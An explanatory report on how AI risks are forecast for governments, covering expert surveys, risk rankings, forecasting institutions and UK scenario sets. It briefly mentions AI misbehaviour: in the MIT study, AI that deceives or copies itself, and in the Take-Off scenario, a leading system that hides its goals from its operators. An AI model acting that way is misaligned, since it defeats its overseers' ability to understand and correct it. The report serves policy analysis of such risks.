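# Forecasting the risks of advanced AI for policymakers: methods, institutions and limits

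## What governments want from AI risk forecasts, and who makes them

AI risk forecasting is the attempt to estimate what harm advanced AI may do, how likely that harm is and when it might happen. "Advanced" refers to leading general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, and their successors. The harms range from job losses and large-scale fraud, through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, to the possibility that people lose control of the systems. Expert opinion varies widely. In July 2023 the co-chairs of a new expert group at the OECD, an organisation of 38 member countries that works on economic and social policy, described views ranging from a golden age for humanity to its extinction.

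Ministers and officials have to decide when to regulate, what to prepare for and where to spend money, even though that argument is unresolved. A document that helps with one of these decisions may be nearly useless for another.

### Matching the product to the decision

Governments need a ranked list of AI risks to decide what to spend money on, because they can't fund work on all of them. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, its staff maintain a database of more than 1,600 risks, gathered from over 65 frameworks and papers. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) offers something close to a ranked list, with ten priority risks, including increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks, and ten priority benefits. An official can use such a list to decide which risks to look at, but not to tell when the harm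 will come or how much worse the listed risks are than those left out.

To prepare for advanced AI, a ministry with a ten-year plan needs a range of scenarios so that it can check whether the plan would work in quite different futures. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, and treats estimates of how likely each one is as outside its scope. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND. They compare it to defence planning, where planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable one is.

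Governments deciding when to regulate need a date or a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that most members of an expert panel expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, with a median date of 2050. AGI is roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people can. Whether a legislator should care about that date depends on what she wants to regulate. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security rules should follow what AI systems can do, because a dangerous capability can cause damage before many people have access to it. They think workforce policy can respond to effects that economists observe in the labour market, and that investment in innovation should go ahead whatever one believes about dates.

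They also complain about bare probabilities. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. Two people who accept the same forecast may also make different decisions, because they weigh security against innovation differently or face different constraints on how fast they can move.

### Risk, forecast and foresight

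Risk is the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity, as defined in the EU's AI Act. Suppose a certain kind of AI-enabled fraud has a 1% chance each year of costing a country £1 billion, while an attack on its power grid has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of costing £100 billion. The expected loss, likelihood multiplied by severity, is £10 million a year for both. Few governments would treat them alike, because a treasury can absorb a £1 billion loss but might not be able to absorb a £100 billion one. How much risk to tolerate is a value judgement. Some participants at an expert meeting in November 2024 wanted to keep that judgement separate from the empirical question of how large a risk is (OECD, 2025).

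A forecast is a statement about a future event that someone can later check, usually with a probability attached, such as "there is a 5% chance that an AI-enabled attack will shut down a national power grid for a day before 2030". Foresight is the structured exploration of several possible futures, without any claim about which will happen. Nobody will be able to grade the British scenarios as they could a forecast, because their makers expect the real future to mix elements of all five. The only test is whether officials made better plans because they used the scenarios, which is much harder to find out.

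Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm are also easily confused. The claim that an AI system will be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in software is a forecast of capability. To forecast harm, a forecaster must also estimate who will have the system, whether they will want to attack anyone with it and how fast defenders will repair the flaws. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The time between these stages has varied. Productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

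A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND team discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap reflects how the questions were worded rather than beliefs about how slowly economies change. Officials are sensitive to wording too. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

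### Calibration and deep uncertainty

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about 70 of them occur, she is well calibrated. If only 40 occur, a minister should give less weight to her next 70% forecast. Forecasts made in words can't be checked this way. As Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of forecasting research, points out, "probably" might mean 60% or 90%.

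Checking forecasters' accuracy requires a supply of forecasts with known outcomes, which does not exist for AGI. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can be well calibrated on short-term questions, but the RAND team warns that this does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented transformative events.

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. The pace of AI progress to 2030 is an example. For the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consulted experts and reviewed the evidence available up to October 2025. They could not rule out a plateau at roughly the October 2025 level, slower progress, continued rapid progress, or an acceleration to systems that broadly surpass human abilities. They assigned no probabilities to these outcomes,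 and the experts had little confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress.

The Government Office for Science goes further and holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be reduced by more data or calculation. That seems too strong. Its own scenarios of June 2026 include a slowdown but no full stop, and it says without qualification that capabilities will continue to increase. The two teams built their scenarios differently, which limits what the contrast can show, but the extra months of evidence may well have made a plateau seem less plausible. Professional forecasters still attach probabilities to questions of this kind. Much of the disagreement between forecasters and foresight practitioners is about whether those probabilities carry any information.

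### From university centres to government commissions

For most of its history, this work was done at universities with private money. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, polled participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median answer gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. A few years later, Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and the median respondent gave even odds by some point between 2040 and 2050. Cambridge set up its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. In 2018, researchers from both universities, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which shifted the focus from distant superintelligence to what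 criminals and hostile states might do with AI within about five years. In November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The declaration that governments signed there became the mandate for the *International AI Safety Report*, which has an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Governments are usually said to have begun commissioning such work themselves at Bletchley, although the OECD had convened its own experts four months earlier.

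### Producers inside government

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures first met on 13 July 2023. It had 54 members from at least 21 countries, drawn from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Under the OECD's concept note, the group's remit covers milestones in advanced AI, benefits and risks over the medium and long term, policies to shape them, and good practice in AI safety. It also includes AGI because, according to the note, governments should plan for the possibility well ahead even though experts disagree about its likelihood and timing.

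The group cannot make binding decisions. It is run by the OECD's AI and foresight staff and belongs to a network of experts that informally advises the OECD's working party on AI governance, the official body for AI policy. Under the concept note, members meet for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks and may not attribute what they hear to any speaker.

According to the OECD record of the first meeting, members hoped to give policymakers plausible trajectories against which governments could test present and future regulation, and they preferred to report disagreement rather than force a consensus. Some wanted policy recommendations, while others wanted to settle the underlying values first. They also disagreed about how much attention AGI and existential risk deserve beside more immediate harms. In its first year the group sorted through more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy steps.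 The OECD's Global Strategy Group also used the members' scenarios as a key input to a meeting on AI governance. By November 2024 members broadly agreed that their advantage over other bodies was in developing scenarios.

The Government Office for Science, which works under the UK's chief scientific adviser, produces AI scenarios for policy teams across Whitehall. It built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts and published it in 2025. For the 2026 set, it worked with the AI Security Institute and the government's technology department. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them. The office states that the scenarios are not a statement of policy.

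The United Nations has created two bodies of its own. In October 2023, the Secretary-General appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed a standing scientific panel. The General Assembly established the 40-member panel in August 2025 to summarise for member states what research shows about AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

### Producers outside government

CSER studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, provided seed money. CSER adapts foresight methods from other fields, and its researchers urged a House of Lords committee to make more use of them in official risk assessment in *Foresight for unknown, long-term and emerging risks, Approaches and Recommendations*. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes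 list the centre's partners, including the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence, the UN's disaster-risk office, OpenAI and DeepMind. They also reproduce a summary in which CSER says it changed international norms on the publication of AI research. CSER wrote that summary for a national exercise that grades universities on their impact, so this is best read as an interested party's claim.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) grew out of research by its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, into why some people predict more accurately than others. It describes its task as designing practical forecasting tools with policymakers and non-profit organisations and testing them in large experiments. An early project brought together over 200 domain experts and skilled forecasters to debate threats to humanity over the next century. FRI's funders have included Coefficient Giving,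 formerly Open Philanthropy, which closed its dedicated forecasting fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes some forecasting grants through other programmes. The field depends on a small number of donors, which makes it vulnerable when one of them changes its priorities.

RAND is a non-profit with a long record of research for the US government. Its centre for AI and security started the 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues without a commission from a client, and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The review's recommendations on how to use forecasts are mainly for American policymakers. Language models wrote most of the text. The human researchers supplied the outline and checked the references, and they report that early drafts cited some papers that did not exist. Because the review is a synthesis of other people's work, its value depends on that checking.

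The MIT AI Risk Initiative is part of a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and works closely with the University of Queensland. It maintains a database of AI risks, catalogues incidents in which AI has caused harm, and surveys experts about emerging risks. Regulators, companies and auditors can use all of this free of charge.

These producers overlap. The heads of RAND and CSER attended the OECD group's first meeting, as did Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Hobbs and colleagues thank the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report* for its input, and that report in turn cites the MIT group. These links help good work spread quickly, but a minister who finds the same risk near the top of three documents may be reading the views of one circle of experts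 three times. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The OECD group, which has a co-chair from IBM, does not meet that standard. But excluding company staff would deprive forecasters of knowledge about unreleased systems that outsiders don't have.

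## Horizon scans and expert surveys that rank AI risks

Several of these bodies began by asking experts which AI risks deserve attention first. An organiser can produce a ranking within months, using only a list of risks, a few dozen willing participants and survey software. How useful the ranking is depends on details that summaries for ministers seldom include, such as how the organiser worded the question and combined the answers.

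### From a long list to a short one

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for emerging issues, which experts then sort and rank. CSER distinguishes exploratory scans for the first signs of something new from issue-centred scans for more evidence about a known problem. Its researchers have taken part in scans of bioengineering, public health and conservation, and the steps are much the same for AI.

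Participants send in candidate issues and the organisers merge the duplicates. Each participant scores every issue in private. The group then compares scores and reasons, and everyone scores again in private. The organisers rank the issues by their average new score.

Suppose one of the issues is fraud with cloned voices. A bank's head of technology scores it 3 out of 10 because her bank no longer takes instructions by telephone. A police investigator scores it 9 because most of the victims he meets are pensioners who thought they were talking to a grandchild. After reading his reasons, she raises her score to 7, and their average rises from 6 to 8.

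The best-known version of this procedure is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. After each round, a facilitator sends the panel an anonymised summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Panellists with extreme answers have to justify them, and everyone may revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank and the pressure to conform. In an open meeting, a panellist might keep quiet about a risk that a famous economist had already dismissed, and others might follow whoever sounded most certain.

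Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that two experts may disagree only because they read a definition differently or because one had not thought of an argument, so differences that remain after another round are more likely to be real. But people may also drift towards the group's answer just because they have seen it, so a narrower spread is weak evidence of learning unless participants can point to the argument that changed their minds.

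Some organisers have stopped aiming for consensus. Under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants argue openly in a workshop and then submit their final estimates anonymously. CSER has used variations on this protocol, and advises organisers to secretly ask a few participants to argue against any emerging consensus. It also uses numbers sparingly, mostly for when an issue might emerge and how urgently it needs further research.

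### Four surveys and their questions

Organisers of AI surveys have applied this procedure loosely. The OECD surveyed its Expert Group on AI Futures in 2023. The UN's advisory body on AI commissioned the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, whose results appear in *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024). The UN also surveyed a much broader group about global risks of every kind for its first Global Risk Report, and put the questionnaire online (United Nations, 2024). The study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT, however, is a full Delphi exercise.

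| Exercise | Who answered | What they rated | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by the OECD | Members of its Expert Group on AI Futures | Importance and actionability of 131 risks, benefits and solutions, from 0 to 10 | None for importance; 10 to 20 years for actionability |
| Pulse Check, United Nations | 348 experts from 68 countries | Concern that 14 kinds of harm would grow, from 1 to 5 | 18 months from May 2024 |
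| Global Risk Report, United Nations | Over 1,100 people in 136 countries | Likelihood, impact and interaction of global risks, including AI | To 2050 |
| Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts from 37 countries | Probability of five levels of harm from 24 risks | Five years from late 2025 |

The OECD compiled its list of 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions) from its own research, earlier events and suggestions from the expert group. For each item, it asked the group's members "how important is it that governments focus on this item?" and told them to weigh both the size and the probability of the impact. Members also rated how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, assuming the political will existed. OECD staff plotted the two scores against each other and named the four corners of the chart. They later renamed "low-hanging fruit" as "policy opportunities"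 and "not worth it" as "not high priority".

Members asked the staff to make clear that a low actionability score meant a problem was hard, not that it was a low priority. Their concern was reasonable, because when the staff chose material for scenarios, they took the top fifth of items by importance and kept only those in the top half for actionability. This excluded important problems that looked difficult to solve.

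A year later the OECD published its ten priorities of each kind. The ten risks in the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary of the 2024 report, are:

- sophisticated cyber threats
- manipulation and disinformation
- races between companies and countries
- AI systems with misaligned objectives
- excessive concentration of power
- incidents in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- governments that cannot keep up
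- opaque systems that nobody can hold to account
- worsening inequality

The benefits include faster scientific discovery and better healthcare, and the policy priorities include clearer liability rules and bans on some uses. The OECD says the report distills research and expert insight, so the list is not simply the ten highest scores in the survey.

For the Pulse Check, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy asked people to rate their concern that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" within 18 months. Damage to the integrity of information ranked first, with 78% of respondents concerned or very concerned, followed by states' use of AI in armed conflict at 75% and inequality arising from control of the technology at 74%. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems or unexpected interactions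 between them. The United Nations has called this the most comprehensive global horizon scan of AI risks to date, but it was a single questionnaire with no second round. The 18 months ended in November 2025, but the answers can't be scored for accuracy because respondents rated their concern rather than making forecasts.

The Global Risk Report has the widest reach of the four and is the least selective about its respondents. The United Nations told them that they needed no specialised knowledge of any risk, since it wanted the perceptions of governments, universities, companies and civil society. According to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, a summary by a Canadian think tank on sustainable development, respondents expected a new pandemic in 2032–2039 and a space-based event in 2040–2050, after the AI risks in the title. It is hard to see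 what knowledge could support that sequence, since a pandemic is, as far as anyone can tell, about as likely to begin in 2029 as in 2035. The order may mostly reflect what respondents were reading about at the time.

The MIT team ran its three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". In later rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments written by a language model.

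With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks received an average probability of catastrophe by 2030 of at least 10%. The highest were dangerous capabilities (such as AI that can deceive, design weapons or copy itself) at 21.5% and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%, including weapons, environmental harm and unemployment.

### Testing the 10% figure

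MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public web page, lists the count of 18 out of 24 as its first finding. The definition of catastrophe covers ten areas of harm and doesn't require mass death. A risk qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm such as a global loss of privacy.

Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage, but few people would put that loss in the same class as a million deaths. The MIT team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after pilot testing, because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Fairly ordinary harm could still reach $100 billion if an expert adds up losses over the whole five years. One panellist thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, which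 comes to $100 billion by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also say that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line.

The published probabilities are means, and a few very high answers can raise a mean substantially. If nine experts give a catastrophe a 2% chance and one gives it 90%, the mean is 10.8% and the median, the middle answer, is 2%. A press release could cite the mean to say that experts see a chance of more than 10%, even though nine of the ten put it at 2%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives 3.6%.

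A minister who thinks each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right has good reason to use the mean, 10.8%, as her probability. If she used the median, she would ignore the dissenter altogether. But the dissenter may have misread the question or have a fixed opinion, in which case one bad answer outweighs nine good ones in the mean. None of these figures is simply correct, so she needs to see the spread of answers before she can choose.

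Saeri and colleagues report that median scores for expected harm cluster around "substantial", the middle level of the scale, while experts "diverge sharply" over the probability of catastrophe. The 95% intervals beside the headline figures show how precisely the study estimated the panel's mean, not how much its members disagree. These intervals narrow as the panel grows, even if disagreement stays the same.

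The intervals allow a rough estimate of how widely the answers varied. For weapons and cyberattacks, the mean is 21.0% and the interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. If all 84 experts who claimed knowledge of that risk rated it, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Nobody can answer below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the mean almost certainly comes from many low answers and a tail of very high ones. If the answers follow a beta distribution (a standard skewed curve), the median is about 5%, or about 9% if only 66 of the 84 experts answered. These medians are estimates from summary figures, but the MIT team has put its data online, and any ministry that wants to rely on the 18-out-of-24 result should have someone calculate the actual medians first.

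The answer format may also have raised the figures. People who divide probability among listed categories tend towards equal shares, which here would be 20% for each severity level. That could help explain why all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures in place. One of the 24 is exposure to toxic content, which one panellist wrote was unlikely to cause catastrophe on its own. Another is harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale did not cover. Panellists found this risk so hard to rate that the MIT team left it out of the charts and cautioned against reading much into its score.

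Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the individual risks into an overall probability of catastrophe, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. A successful AI-designed weapon, for example, could count under several headings at once. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%, but only if the risks were independent.

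They defend their results by noting that the panel's judgements are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is a generous test, since an estimate of 10% would pass it against any figure from 1% to 100%. They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and cite American guidelines on dam safety. Engineers who apply those guidelines have records of past dam failures and a fairly clear idea of what a failure would do. The MIT panel had neither for most of its 24 risks. Its result is good evidence that many specialists think very large harm from AI is plausible this decade, but it is too weak a basis for a regulatory threshold.

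### What officials cannot learn from a ranking

Most rankings don't include probabilities that can be tested. An item at the top of the OECD's list could have a 50% or a 1% chance of happening, and its position would be the same. The single score for importance also combines likelihood with severity, so an official can't tell from an 8 for cyberattacks whether to spend money on routine security or on backup generators.

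Rankings also exaggerate small differences. In the MIT study, the five most severe risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. Dangerous capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks tied at 3.49. An official who spent less on countering false information because it ranked fifth would be acting on a gap of 0.05 points.

Timing is also mostly absent. Members of the OECD group complained that the survey covered AI's impact but largely ignored the speed of its development, which affects how well governments can respond. The OECD promised separate work on time horizons and later ran a probability exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind.

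Overlap between items is a less obvious problem, and it can change which risk ranks first. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Several items on these lists also cause other items. Competitive races are dangerous because rushed companies may release unsafe systems, and opaque systems make almost every other problem harder to detect. Adding up such items counts the same harm more than once.

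How organisers divide the list of risks matters most when people have a fixed number of votes. The MIT team asked all 272 experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. Large-scale disinformation was chosen by 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality, which is largely a result of misinformation, by 21.6%. If the team had combined the last two, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts would have chosen the combined risk, depending on how many had picked both, and it might well have come first even with the experts' opinions unchanged.

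### Whose ranking it is

The order also depends on which experts are surveyed. In the Pulse Check, malicious use by criminals and terrorists ranked third among men and sixth among women, and the positions were reversed for discrimination against marginalised groups. Respondents from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, put damage to information first, while those from the rest of the world put armed conflict first. The average scores are close together, so modest differences of opinion can reorder the list.

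The UN's organisers kept inviting people from under-represented regions while the survey was open, and about half of their respondents came from outside the Western group. MIT's panel was less balanced, with about 79% of those whose region is known coming from North America or Europe. Two people were from Africa, the region where the Pulse Check found the most concern. Only nine worked at a leading AI company and twelve in government. The MIT team recruited partly through a public self-nomination form, and it acknowledges that volunteers may worry about AI risk more than other experts do.

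Another weakness of the MIT ranking is that different people rated different risks. Most of the 34 people who rated environmental harm did not rate weapons. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, as Saeri and colleagues suspect, and some kinds of specialist worry more than others, the ranking partly reflects how prone each group is to worry. Overreliance on AI was the eighth most common concern when everyone could choose from the whole list, but twentieth by the specialists' severity scores. The team suggests that people may have voted for vivid risks outside their own field, or for harms that the severity scale did not capture. Either explanation would make one of the two rankings a poor guide, but it is unclear from the data which one.

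Panel members can share a bias towards what they already know. Some members of the OECD group thought this had raised the scores for AI safety, and for risks compared with benefits. CSER recommends recruiting people from different disciplines and countries, with different prior beliefs and experience of policy, so that someone is likely to notice what the others take for granted. It also warns that a badly run scan can do more harm than good if the organisers write up the results uncritically.

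Because rankings are sensitive to method, comparing them over time is risky. In May 2024 the UN's respondents ranked unintended autonomous actions near the bottom of 14 harms. In late 2025 the MIT panel gave AI systems that pursue their own goals a roughly 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. Expert opinion may have shifted in those 16 months, but the MIT panel was also answering a different question and looking five years ahead instead of 18 months. Measuring a change of opinion would require asking the same people the same question again, as members of the OECD group proposed in 2023.

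### Why organisers rank risks anyway

The organisers know most of this and still think rankings are useful. Saeri and colleagues note that setting priorities is part of standard guidance on risk management. They chose specialists over people with a record of accurate forecasting because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. A good argument for rankings is that they can be right even when the probabilities are wrong. If every expert exaggerates by a factor of five, the order is unchanged. This argument fails only if experts on some risks exaggerate more than experts on others, which is a real danger in this study because each risk had its own set of raters.

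Horizon scans appeal to CSER because useful knowledge about a new threat is scattered among people who rarely talk to one another. A scan gives them a structured way to pool it when there are too few data for a statistical model. Scans also usually rank issues by their priority for further research, which limits the harm from a mistake. If an issue turns out to be trivial, someone has wasted a few months studying it, whereas a government that bans a product on the same evidence could do much more damage.

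The UN has a more political reason for ranking risks. Respondents to the Global Risk Report survey named a lack of risk prioritisation as one of the barriers to joint action, alongside mistrust and gaps in information. The advisory body behind the Pulse Check argued that if only some countries choose the priorities, the resulting policies could miss the concerns of much of humanity. Disagreement between regions is therefore a useful result, and averaging the responses would hide it. The body also thought that governments should go beyond ranking and ask who is at risk from each harm. Its respondents most often named marginalised communities and the global South.

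The OECD calculated each item's average score and how much members disagreed about it, so that the group could spend its meetings on the subjects where members differed most. Its staff also turned the highest-scoring items into pairs of desirable and undesirable futures, such as AI's benefits being widely shared or going to a select few. They planned to develop these into scenarios for the group's next meeting, on 9 November 2023, where members would work out which policies might lead towards the better futures.

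## Scenario sets and role-play exercises

Ranking risks means considering them one at a time, but a policy has to work when several things have changed at once. Planners therefore write scenarios, each an internally consistent account of one possible future, and ask how their policy would fare in it. Because they could write hundreds, choosing a handful that cover the important differences is hard. The British government has published enough about its method to show how it makes that choice.

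### From 32 combinations to five

For *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the Government Office for Science began in 2023 with 27 factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both important to the outcome and hard to predict. The five were what AI systems will be able to do, who owns them and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and the state of international relations.

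For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, systems improve gradually and respond to prompts under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of AGI sets its own goals and improves itself. The team called this split unrealistically binary but needed it to keep the number of combinations manageable, since five uncertainties with two outcomes each already give 32.

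Morphological analysis can shorten such a list without requiring analysts to write 32 stories. They take each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties and ask whether both could be true in the same world. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs, and rejecting a pair rules out the eight of the 32 combinations that contain it.

Mass job losses and low adoption of AI by businesses are a good example of two outcomes to rule out as a pair. An employer can't replace its staff with a system it doesn't use, and the Government Office for Science's 2026 report states that significant job displacement would require higher adoption. An analyst who accepts this can delete every combination that contains both outcomes, whatever its assumptions about safety or geopolitics.

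The example also shows that these checks rarely rest on logic alone. A few very large employers might automate heavily while most firms hardly use AI, and the office concedes that uneven adoption could still displace many workers. If the analyst wrongly rules out the pair, she discards a quarter of the possible futures. She can also be too lenient. One of the 2023 scenarios combined widespread job losses with middling adoption. When the office revised it in 2026, it raised adoption from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale because the scenario only made sense if a great many firms used AI.

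Thirteen combinations passed the checks in 2023, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because they were not voting on likelihood, they could choose an interesting future over a dull but much more probable one. The team also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would require government action, which the scenarios were meant to exclude.

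The winners were these:

- Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which developers release powerful open-source agents that cause accidents and help attackers
- AI Disrupts the Workforce, in which capable but narrow systems owned by large technology companies replace workers
- AI Wild West, in which many moderately capable systems spread and the authorities can't keep track of them
- Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, in which one system may be so general that nobody can test it for every use
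- AI Disappoints, in which progress is slower than investors hoped

The full report is dated January 2024, but the office published it only in April 2025. Short versions of all five scenarios had already appeared in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, written in October 2023 for the Bletchley summit. Outsiders could therefore read the scenarios early but had to wait 18 months for the full account of the method and the templates for using it. The delay mattered because the team had warned that parts of the scenarios might soon become dated, and that it might have missed some evidence because it had worked so quickly.

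### The set of June 2026

The Government Office for Science kept the method and most of the uncertainties when it updated the scenarios. After comments from peer reviewers, it separated job displacement from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, where 1 and 5 are the two extreme outcomes. The scale covers only what the office considers plausible by 2030, so a score of 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

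The five new scenarios follow three technological trajectories. In the first, progress slows, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, progress continues until AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the third, progress accelerates, and AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
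|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slower | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slower | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Accelerated | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete and that the best systems are open to everyone. A high score for security means that systems behave as intended and that misuse is rarer and less severe.

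The two middle scenarios are the most instructive because they assume the same AI capabilities but describe different economies. A forecaster who predicted those capabilities perfectly would still not know which economy to expect. In both scenarios, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading systems, firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and unemployment reaches recession levels.

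Slow Burn succeeds AI Disappoints. The office changed the emphasis because it now thinks companies could find new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed, so AI is unlikely to disappoint outright. Open Frontier replaces AI Wild West, with more on the benefits of open systems and a lower capability score. The office added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. It also merged Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge into Take-Off, where the leading system hides its goals from its operators while the United States and China race each other.

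These changes leave two gaps. One of the 2023 scenarios was about highly capable systems that anyone could download, but no scenario in the new set combines strong capability with wide-open access. In the three scenarios where capability scores 3 or more, access never scores above 3. Adoption scores at least 4 in all three, although the office acknowledges that laws, culture or cost could keep adoption of highly capable AI low. A department that worries about either possibility will have to write its own scenario.

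The scores are only rough labels. For instance, the Access score in Slow Burn is 3 in the scenario's main text but 2 in the annex that explains the changes.

The office kept its rule that the scenarios should assume no new policy from the UK government. The 2023 team admitted that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030, but assuming no response gives every department the same starting point. The Augmented Growth scenario seems to depart from this rule, because allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on shared safety standards. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, so the scenario appears to assume a British decision that officials might want to test.

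### Running a policy through two futures

Stress-testing a policy means asking how it would perform in each scenario and changing it where it fails. The Government Office for Science gives officials a grid with four questions to answer for every scenario. What would make the policy easier or harder to deliver? Would people in 2030 call it a success or a failure? Who would benefit, and who would lose? What should the department start, stop or change now?

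Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions proposes to pay for a year of retraining for anyone who loses an office job to AI. The courses teach people to install and audit AI systems, and the money comes from general taxation.

In Slow Burn, few people would qualify for the scheme. Some employers dismiss junior staff, but others just hire fewer of them, and graduates who never get a first job wouldn't qualify because they haven't lost one. Those who did qualify would find only a limited number of jobs installing and auditing AI, so many people who finished the courses would be competing for the same posts. The scheme would probably look expensive for the small problem it addressed.

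The Transformation Economy scenario would overwhelm the retraining scheme. From 2029 there are sudden, large job losses, and only half of the people displaced find new work. The new jobs mainly require manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so the courses would train people for the wrong work. Income tax receipts fall as welfare spending rises, so the Treasury would have the least money to spare when the most people applied.

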